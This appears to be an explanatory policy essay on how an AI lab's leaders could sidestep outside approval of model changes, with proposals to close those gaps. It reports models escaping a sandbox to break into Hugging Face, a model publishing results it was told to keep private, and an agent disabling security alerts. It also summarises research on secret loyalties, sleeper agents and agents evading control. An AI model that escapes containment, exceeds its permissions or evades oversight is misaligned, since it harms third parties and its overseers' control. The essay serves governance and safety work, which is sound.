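# How an AI lab's leaders could avoid outside approval of model changes, and how to close the gaps

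## What outside approval covers and how a change can miss it

Outside approval of model changes means that an AI lab needs consent from someone it does not manage before certain changes to its models take effect. Labs here are companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them. The outside keyholder is whoever gives or withholds consent. It could be a regulator, a panel of experts under contract, or a committee of a parent organisation that the lab's managers do not control.

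A change is not allowed to go ahead without a keyholder's approval. Auditors don't have that power, and neither do embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the evaluators' task is to assess. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think even the evaluators' access falls well short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

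An approval trigger is the event that makes outside consent necessary, such as the start of a training run, the first use by staff, or release to the public. If a lab's leaders make a change that matches no trigger, they need no consent and break no rule. This is the easiest way around a keyholder, because it takes neither forgery nor open defiance.

### How a lab makes and changes a model

A frontier model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In the first stage of development, pre-training, engineers adjust the weights over weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips, until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. An outsider could hold a veto before this stage begins. They would have to base their decision on the lab's plan, including the amount of computation, the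 data and the security around the weights, because there would be no model to test yet.

Post-training makes the model usable. Staff first train it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work alone on long tasks. Labs normally also keep a helpful-only model, which complies without the usual refusals, for internal testing.

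A veto partway through post-training makes more sense than it did a few years ago. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that labs train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, OpenAI said that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The lab would write that documentation itself, so it would amount to outside approval only if someone outside the lab had to accept it before the run continued.

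Next the lab's staff begin to use the model, as do its automated systems, which write code, run experiments and help to train later models. Some versions are only ever used internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and a keyholder's consent could be required at that stage. Release to customers comes after that, and is the consent point most people have in mind. By then the keyholder can examine a finished model and its test results, but a refusal at that point would also hurt the company most.

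A model can keep changing after release. Engineers fine-tune it (train it further, with far less data and computation than the original run took). They may also merge it with another model, compress it, or use its outputs to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. Each of these produces a derivative, a new model with its own weights. The operator can also change the product without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user speaks to it), loosening a filter, connecting a new tool, or routing some requests to a different model. The weights and these settings together make up the deployed configuration. If the keyholder's approval covers only the weights, it stays formally valid even when the rest of the product changes into something the keyholder never saw.

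Whoever drafts an approval rule has to choose when to require consent. Requiring it before training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but the keyholder has little evidence to go on. Requiring it at release gives the keyholder plenty of evidence, but the lab may already have used the model internally for months. Requiring it for every change after release would produce too many requests, because operators adjust prompts and filters all the time. A keyholder who receives hundreds of requests a week will start approving them unread. Any workable rule therefore leaves out some changes, and the lab's leaders will know which ones.

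### Why the rule has to bind the lab's leaders

Junior staff already work under internal controls such as access permissions, code review and a safety team that can object. The leaders wrote those controls and can grant exceptions to them. In most arrangements, they also decide what the keyholder is told. A rule that stops a rogue engineer but not the chief executive therefore adds little to the controls the lab already had.

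In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most serious reason to worry about leaders in particular. They note that even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to a single leader, which would remove this check. In their example, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will later comply with instructions that are unethical but legal, including one to tamper with its successor.

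The tampering they mean is a secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Government officials or foreign adversaries might plant one, but the authors think a project's own leaders are the greatest risk. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could direct it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without anyone else knowing. Those models would design their successors, and so on, until secretly loyal systems were running inside the military.

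The remaining danger in their account is exclusive access, which involves no tampering. A few executives keep the strongest model to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking while everyone else has a weaker one.

All this is a forecast of risk, and no one has documented a case of a lab leader planting a secret loyalty or using a model to take power. The paper, published in April 2025, states that all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of that time. The experimental evidence it cites consists of proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The chain of secret loyalties runs through AI systems that do a lab's research for it, and that premise has since come closer. Christiano cited OpenAI's own prediction that it might be able to automate AI research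 fully within 18 months. His personal guess was anywhere from several months to several years, and his concern was humans losing control of AI rather than a coup.

One objection is that a leader bent on seizing power would first scrap the approval rule. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It replies that leaders cannot remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that leaders may only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity. This reply works if the lab cannot change the outside approver's powers, but it is much weaker if the lab's own board can amend them.

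The argument for binding leaders doesn't depend on the possibility of a coup, because executives also have launch dates and competitors, and a review takes time. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board.

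### The nearest existing keyholder

The closest thing to an outside approver at a leading lab is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a public mission in its charter alongside its duties to shareholders.) The committee was weaker when it began in May 2024, when its members included Altman and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay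 a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee that year.

The committee's powers gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices oversee charities, not to object. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and its commitments to Delaware appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under both, the committee remains part of the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee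 can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

California's text adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes. These terms make it much firmer than a company policy. However, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent).

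Whether those powers reach beyond releases depends on a few phrases in the California memorandum. The committee's general task is to oversee safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development surely includes training. The approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security as described above", so on a generous reading it extends to training too. But the same sentence makes the right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the practice OpenAI had described in 2024 was about major releases. The memorandum expressly empowers the committee to halt only "the release of models or AI systems", and doesn't mention internal use or training runs.

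A lawyer for the committee would argue that a training run is development, that use by staff is deployment (OpenAI itself writes of "internal deployment"), and that the power to require mitigation measures includes the power to stop either. The company's lawyer would reply that the strongest measure named is halting a release, which cannot apply to a model the company never planned to release. The contract might settle the point, but OpenAI has not made it public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" either, so outsiders do not know which approval rights the committee has in practice.

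Management has made the day-to-day decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight". That version requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the top risk level, Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026. On a careful reading, the committee can currently stop a release, can probably demand safeguards during training, and may or may not be able to veto what the staff use.

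At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that it had met no pushback. This is some evidence against a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no instance of its use. As far as the testimony shows, both formal requests concerned releases. The details remain confidential.

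Less is publicly known about oversight inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models did this while running inside OpenAI, so there was no release to halt. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain reports that it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures that led up to the break-in.

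The committee is outside the company in form, since OpenAI's managers cannot overrule it and it belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints and removes the company's directors. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also joined the company's board after the restructuring, and Altman sits on both. The OpenAI Foundation later added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

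In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its own board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the company, so the committee now has two members without a vote there. Delaware required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's memorandum calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve on the nonprofit board alone. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so on a strict reading of "current" his appointment does not meet that term.

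The weakest point is probably the process for changing the committee's powers. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of a material change, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. A board that includes the chief executive could therefore follow the correct procedure and narrow the committee's remit, and the attorney general would need some other ground to stop it.

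### An invented lab and its four changes

Ostrel is an invented lab. Its outside keyholder is a panel of three experts, none employed by Ostrel. Under their one-sentence approval rule, Ostrel must obtain the panel's consent before it releases a new frontier model. In December the panel tests and approves a model called Ostrel-4. Over the next quarter the lab makes four changes.

| Month | What Ostrel does | The reason its leaders give | Why they do not ask the panel |
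|---|---|---|---|
| January | Trains Ostrel-4R, a variant with much more reinforcement learning, for its own researchers and their automated agents | It is a research tool | Ostrel will never release it |
| February | Fine-tunes Ostrel-4 for a government customer, using about 1% of the original computation; the result refuses fewer requests | The customer's work keeps running into refusals | They regard it as the approved model, adapted |
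| Early March | Adds a paragraph to the public assistant's system prompt on how to answer questions about Ostrel and its chief executive | The answers were inconsistent | The weights have not changed |
| Late March | Ships Ostrel-4.1, which has further post-training and can work unsupervised for longer | It is a minor update | They do not consider it a new model |

All four reasons could be honest and all four changes harmless. But by the end of March, Ostrel's researchers rely on a stronger model than any the panel has seen, a government office uses one with weaker refusals, and the public assistant has new instructions about the man who runs the company. The panel's December approval still stands, and Ostrel has followed the rule as written.

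A broader rule would catch some of this. If first use by anyone, including staff, triggered the rule, Ostrel-4R would need consent in January. But the panel would still learn that Ostrel-4R existed only if someone at Ostrel told them, and the people best placed to do so would rather not ask for consent. Each of the four changes therefore raises two separate questions, whether the rule covers it and whether anyone outside could tell if it happened.

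## Covering models that are never released

Models like Ostrel-4R, which a lab keeps for its own use, may become more common. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that some may never be released. Labs' reasons are mostly commercial. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest staff, and a model that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on sale to competitors. If outside consent is required only at release, labs have another reason to keep models in-house.

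A wider rule has to define internal use, and the usual definition could let a lab exclude a model that the public can also use. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Suppose Ostrel gives its researchers a copy of the public assistant that can also launch training runs. Ostrel could say that the model is available to everyone, so its use is not internal. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, avoid this by counting any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

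### Four possible triggers

A rule requiring outside approval at release is the easiest for a lab to accept, since release happens on a known date, but it misses everything that happens earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an agent used internally could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or recruit human supporters. Some of this could happen during training, so a test before release would come too late.

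If first use by staff on real work were the trigger, Ostrel-4R would have gone to the panel in January. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model may pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A drafter can avoid this problem by tying the trigger to a permission. OpenAI already treats one such moment as a boundary, according to a Japanese news report on its post of 18 November 2026, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff first use a model in an isolated research environment and later use it outside, for example in the employee version of ChatGPT, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Someone has to switch that access on, and the rule can use that date. The drawback is that researchers wait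 for their best tool, and wait again for every strong variant.

A narrower rule would require consent only when a model first helps to build or test another one. This would target the chain of secret loyalties that Forethought described. At the leading labs, though, the rule would hardly be narrower. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code. At that level, almost any strong model the staff adopt will be helping to build the next one within days. The rule would also miss the other danger Forethought described, exclusive access, because a chief executive could use the lab's best model to plan strategy or hack a rival without using it to build or test another model.

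The start of a training run is the earliest trigger, and it covers every model the lab trains itself. It is also the most expensive, because chips stand idle while the keyholder studies the plan. The rule needs a size threshold, since labs run experiments constantly, but a lab can still make something dangerous below that threshold by training an existing model a little further. Consent to train also doesn't settle who may use the resulting model or what it may connect to. Finally, this trigger misses models that a lab gets from a partner, because the lab hasn't started a training run.

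### Harm before release

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 show what each trigger would have caught. In the spring, staff had limited use of an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that its work included mathematics that OpenAI said led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model also did things its users did not want. Transformer reports that staff had told it to keep some benchmark results private, but it got onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, then restored limited access.

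No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and an OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer saw it as a good sign that the company had pulled a well-loved system even though doing so somewhat hurt its own research. That's fair, but Transformer found that OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

A keyholder might not have done better. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these kinds of failure. A panel deciding on first use in the spring would have read the same clean results and probably consented. A staff-use trigger is therefore much more useful if the first consent covers only limited use for a short time, so that the panel decides again once there is evidence from real use.

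The July breach of Hugging Face happened at an earlier stage, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI said in its August report on the breach that the main model involved was an internal research model with no planned release, according to 日本時事新聞. Transformer reported that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails were also involved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers.

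A similar but smaller incident happened in September, during training itself. An agent got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the work stopped only two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

For Ostrel-4R and the two main events, the table shows whether each trigger would have required the lab to get consent before the model did anything.

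| Trigger | Ostrel-4R | The model OpenAI withdrew | The July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No | No | No |
| First use by staff on real work | Yes, in January | Yes, before the failures | No, because staff were testing the models |
| First use in building or testing another model | Yes, once it helps with research on other models | Only if staff used it for that | No, because the models were themselves under test |
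| Start of a training run | Yes, if the run is above the threshold | Yes, if the run was above the threshold | Yes, if the runs were above the threshold |

Only the training trigger covers the breach, but the panel would have judged a plan months before anyone designed the test that went wrong. A less burdensome fix is to treat a risky test as a kind of use. If a model under test can run code or operate tools, the lab would need either consent or a test environment that an outside assessor had recently checked. The assessor has to be from outside the lab because OpenAI was relying on its own isolation measures in July.

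### What the law covers in December 2026

Kwon and Casper compared how five sets of rules in the European Union and the United States treat internal use. None requires a lab to get outside consent before its staff use a model. The rules are useful to a drafter mainly because their wording shows how a leader might argue that an internal model falls outside a rule.

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, can cover internal use, though indirectly. Article 3(11) counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, which triggers many of the Act's duties. The provision on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market, but under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can hardly use a model without building it into a system with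 tools and an interface, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in working use. The recital exempts a company's own models in purely internal processes that are not essential to serving others, except for models with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most powerful), which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, and Kwon and Casper note that the key boundaries remain untested.

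A lab that wanted to avoid the rules would probably point to the research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it no longer applies once the system is in use. Article 2(6) exempts systems made and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper take this to cover models built for safety experiments, for example. They think using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Ostrel's leaders call Ostrel-4R a research tool, but on this reading the label would not exempt it.

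The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it will meet the Act's duties, asks them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure that requires a company's report on a model to describe how the model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A keyholder would want to know something close to this. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report is due when the model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's procedures, plus any serious incidents. This seems to conflict with Recital 97, because if using a model in-house counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

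In the United States, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Kwon and Casper found the two laws' passages on internal use nearly identical in January 2026, as did Transformer in July. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so only release triggers the public reports they require. Both also make large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send regulators regular confidential summaries. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that neither law sets a minimum standard for safety practices. Illinois has signed a similar law, SB 315, which will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good.

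The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a veto because it would prohibit companies from deploying models that do not comply. But it defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could run a very capable model in-house for years without triggering the prohibition. Officials could still demand code, training data and weights, but only from developers they knew about.

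### Why "extensively" matters

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper list what it might refer to, including how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how closely it connects with other systems and how far they rely on its output. These measures can give very different answers for the same model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and cited this as an example of research use on a larger scale than an ordinary release involves. That use might look small if measured by the number of staff, but it could be among the largest internal uses anywhere if measured by computation. Under either law, the company would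 choose the measure and could do so after the fact.

A vague threshold in a reporting law delays some reviews, but it would do more damage in an approval rule because the lab has to know in advance whether it needs consent. Use becomes extensive gradually, and by the time everyone agrees that it is extensive, the model may have been in use for months. The date on which someone first gave a model access to the source code is much harder to dispute.

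The reporting duties are also narrower than a reader might expect. Mackenzie Arnold, in a post that Transformer quotes, observed that the Hugging Face breach seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November 2026. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to businesses of every kind. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If Bonta wins, leaders at every lab will have a reason to take more care with internal testing, but they still won't need anyone's permission.

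### What the labs do on their own

OpenAI's November post describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in the first review, OpenAI tests how well the model follows its developers' intentions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work by staff. The internal version then runs with the same classifiers for cyber and biological misuse as the public version, and OpenAI monitors everything it does. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

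The account gives less detail on who can refuse. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 names nobody outside management who could keep a model from the staff by refusing. The committee's power over internal use is unsettled, so the people who can refuse appear to be OpenAI's own leaders, whom the rule would need to bind. OpenAI's legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is also looser than its post. In it, the company writes that its risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, which allows an assessment before internal use but does not require one.

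Anthropic has let outsiders examine how it uses its models internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, it shared internal documents with METR for a review of its sabotage risk report. They also describe how a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. A keyholder could learn a lot from such assessments, but Anthropic decides what to do about the findings. Charnock and colleagues also quote Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of its development. If a panel's consent had been required only at release, the panel would have considered that model after much of the company already depended on it.

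The documents in which labs set out how their models should behave may not cover internal models either. When Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it had written the text for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as covering the models that power its products, and an internal-only model powers none. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failure to follow Model Spec principles among the things the company tests for, and reports that evidence from internal use feeds into its decisions about training and deployment. In one internal case, an agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as including them. But testing against the Spec does not commit OpenAI to making every internal model follow it. A keyholder should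 ask the lab to state in writing, for each internal model, which document applies and where the model departs from it.

### Helpful-only models and other people's staff

Helpful-only models deliberately depart from those documents. Labs and the keyholder both need them, because testers can't find out how much a model knows about weapons if it refuses to answer questions about them. They are also the models a leader with bad intentions would most want. Transformer describes the risk that a malicious insider could get such a model to run a cyberattack or hand its weights to a foreign government.

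If an approval rule names only "Ostrel-4", the lab's leaders could argue that a helpful-only Ostrel-4 is the same model. The rule should treat it as a separate model that needs its own consent, and the consent should list the people who may use it and the tests they may run. Stix and colleagues propose similar tiered access for advanced internal systems in general, based on need and possibly security clearance. They also want an internal board to oversee these decisions. Such a board would bind the leaders only if they could not appoint or overrule its members.

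A lab could also define "internal" broadly or narrowly to avoid a rule. Suppose Ostrel lets a subsidiary use Ostrel-4R, or a consulting firm whose staff sit in Ostrel's offices, or a cloud company that owns a fifth of its shares. Ostrel would call all of them internal to avoid a rule about release, but would say that none of them are on its payroll to avoid a rule about use by "Ostrel's staff". The federal bill's "custody" test has a similar weakness, because a contractor working on the lab's own machines never takes the model out of the developer's custody. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a lab might also question whether work done elsewhere counts.

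The simplest solution is for the consent requirement to apply to anyone who uses the model with the lab's permission, in any country. It would also cover a strong model that the lab borrows from an affiliate, because otherwise the lab could avoid the rule by moving its training runs to a sister company. Outside evaluators need an exception, since a panel should not have to approve its own testers.

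### The cost to research

The strongest objection to covering unreleased models comes from researchers, including those who work on safety. They study unfinished models because those models may be dangerous, and they try many variants. If a panel had to approve each one, the work that makes models safer would slow down along with everything else. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that using a model can be both operational work and part of its development, and that a badly drawn line between the two could burden legitimate research.

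OpenAI's response to the July breach gives some evidence of how much controls on internal work can burden a lab. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. Many projects stayed paused until engineers could move them to secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the pause had affected safety researchers too. However, this burden came from stopping suddenly and rebuilding systems after a failure, so it is little evidence of how long a lab would wait for a panel that had the documents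 in advance. The response also shows that a leading lab can absorb a two-week delay when its leaders think the reason is good enough.

Other industries already accept outside scrutiny before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper mention that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Drug trials move more slowly than AI research, so the comparison is better support for early scrutiny than for any particular timetable.

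A better answer to the researchers is to require less where the risk is lower, judging risk by the computation behind a model, its access and its purpose. Computation is an easy first filter that exempts thousands of small experiments the panel doesn't need to see, but it works badly for a modest run on top of a powerful model. Access is the most useful of the three. A model in a sealed environment can do much less damage than one with the company's source code and messages, and engineers can show an inspector which permissions it has. Purpose is the easiest to abuse, because any lab can describe a project as safety research, and some projects really are both safety research and product development. Purpose should therefore lower the burden only for work that is also sealed off. A safety team with an isolated model would notify the panel and continue without waiting for approval. The team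 would need consent before connecting the model to the company's systems, which is when its work becomes risky for everyone else.

### A draft clause for Ostrel

A clause built on these points could replace Ostrel's one-sentence rule:

1. Ostrel must have the panel's written consent before anyone uses a covered model outside contained research.
2. Ostrel must have separate consent before a covered model writes code for, trains, monitors or evaluates any other model outside contained research.
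3. Contained research needs only notice to the panel. Research is contained if an assessor whom the panel chose has checked the environment within the past 90 days, the model cannot reach the internet or Ostrel's code, messages and live systems, and only people on a named list can use it. Ostrel may take out findings about the model, but no code, data or plans that the model produced for other work.
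4. Ostrel must give the panel 30 days' notice of any training run that it expects to use more than 10²⁶ operations. If the panel objects within that time, the run needs its consent.
5. Each consent names the users, tasks and access it covers, and lapses after 60 days unless the panel renews it. The panel must answer within 15 working days, and silence is not consent.
6. A covered model is any model at least as capable as the strongest one the panel has approved, or any version of an approved model with weaker refusals or wider access. It does not matter whether Ostrel plans to release it. A new model counts as covered until tests that the panel accepts show otherwise.
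7. "Ostrel" includes its affiliates, and any contractor or partner that uses the model with its permission, in any country. The panel's own assessors need no consent.

The numbers are only starting points. Kwon and Casper use the scale of 10²⁶ operations as an example when they discuss the federal bill, and the 60 days should be shortened if models start to change faster. The notice period in paragraph 4 is a compromise that gives the panel a chance to stop a huge run without making it approve every one.

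Under this clause, paragraph 4 might still not cover Ostrel-4R, since extra reinforcement learning on an existing model could fall below the threshold, but paragraph 1 would. In January the lab could study the model in a sealed environment after telling the panel, but it would need the panel's consent before researchers used the model for their ordinary work. The panel might consent to 40 named researchers using it for data analysis for 60 days, but withhold consent under paragraph 2, since Ostrel wants the automated agents to help train its next model. In March the panel would decide again, with two months of records from real use. If the chief executive asked in the meantime to use Ostrel-4R for the company's dealings with government, he would need a new consent, because the first would cover neither him nor that task.

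Ostrel's leaders would probably try hardest to get around paragraph 3. They could do a year's worth of commercial work inside the sealed environment and call it research, and the panel might have no reason to object until something left the environment. The paragraph therefore limits what may leave. People can disagree about whether a project counts as research, but an assessor can check whether code from the sealed environment has turned up in the training system for Ostrel's next model.

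## Covering fine-tuned and distilled versions

A keyholder approves one set of weights, based on tests of those weights. Further training changes the weights, so the test results no longer describe the model in use. The changes are usually harmless and often improve the model, but whoever does the extra training chooses what to train on, and the original model's test results don't limit that choice.

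A lab accumulates hundreds of derivatives through ordinary engineering. It distils its best model into smaller, cheaper ones, compresses each of them for different chips, fine-tunes them for coding, customer support and particular clients, and keeps other versions for testers, researchers and its own agents. Five product lines in three sizes and two levels of compression make 30 models, and a lab that replaces them monthly makes 360 a year. Kwon and Casper expect variants to multiply fastest inside companies because no customer there needs a stable version, so a single assessed system can fork into several that change separately.

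The rule therefore has to specify which derivatives need new approval. The criterion could be how much computation the change used, whether the model became more capable, or whether its behaviour changed.

### Computation added

Computation is the easiest thing to check, because engineers can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can compare the estimate with records of chip use. The best-known test based on computation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead, which for the most powerful models is a third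 of 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose the original training took 10²⁶ operations, which puts the one-third line at about 3.3 × 10²⁵. A fine-tune of 10²¹ operations falls about 33,000 times below that line. Under the Commission's rule of thumb for large models of the most common design, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training data. For a model with a trillion weights, 10²¹ operations would cover about 170 million tokens, or more than a thousand books. A targeted fine-tune can be much smaller. Six thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly two million times below the line.

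The Commission knows that very little fine-tuning crosses the threshold. Its guidelines call the criterion "primarily forward-looking", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold keeps most companies that adapt a model from taking on a provider's obligations. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which of thousands of businesses should have to produce documentation. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects modifications above the threshold to do so, but it doesn't claim that smaller ones cannot. Using the same threshold in an approval rule would mean assuming that they cannot.

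The threshold does not apply to the lab that built the model. The guidelines treat all development by the original provider after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version explicitly limits the threshold to downstream companies. If Ostrel doubled the computation behind Ostrel-4 with reinforcement learning, the Commission would still regard the result as Ostrel-4.

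Under the AI Act, that reading is stricter on the provider, who must keep assessing and reducing serious risks for as long as the model exists. An approval rule that copied the EU's definition of a model would have the opposite effect, because the panel's consent would also last for as long as the model exists.

When a company adds up the computation behind a distilled model, the Commission lets it leave out the computation that trained the larger parent model, although it must count the computation that generated any private training data. A small model could therefore have a low total even if most of its ability came from a parent trained with 10²⁶ operations.

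When a customer fine-tunes a model through the lab's own service, the Commission also leaves it to be decided case by case whether the lab or the customer has modified the model. It suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. An approval rule should instead hold the lab responsible for any derivative whose weights it controls.

### Capability gained

A capability test compares a derivative's scores with those of the approved model and requires consent if the derivative is better by more than an agreed margin. This would catch a small training run that produces a large gain in capability. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses and then trains on its own codebase, which could make the model much better at navigating the company's systems.

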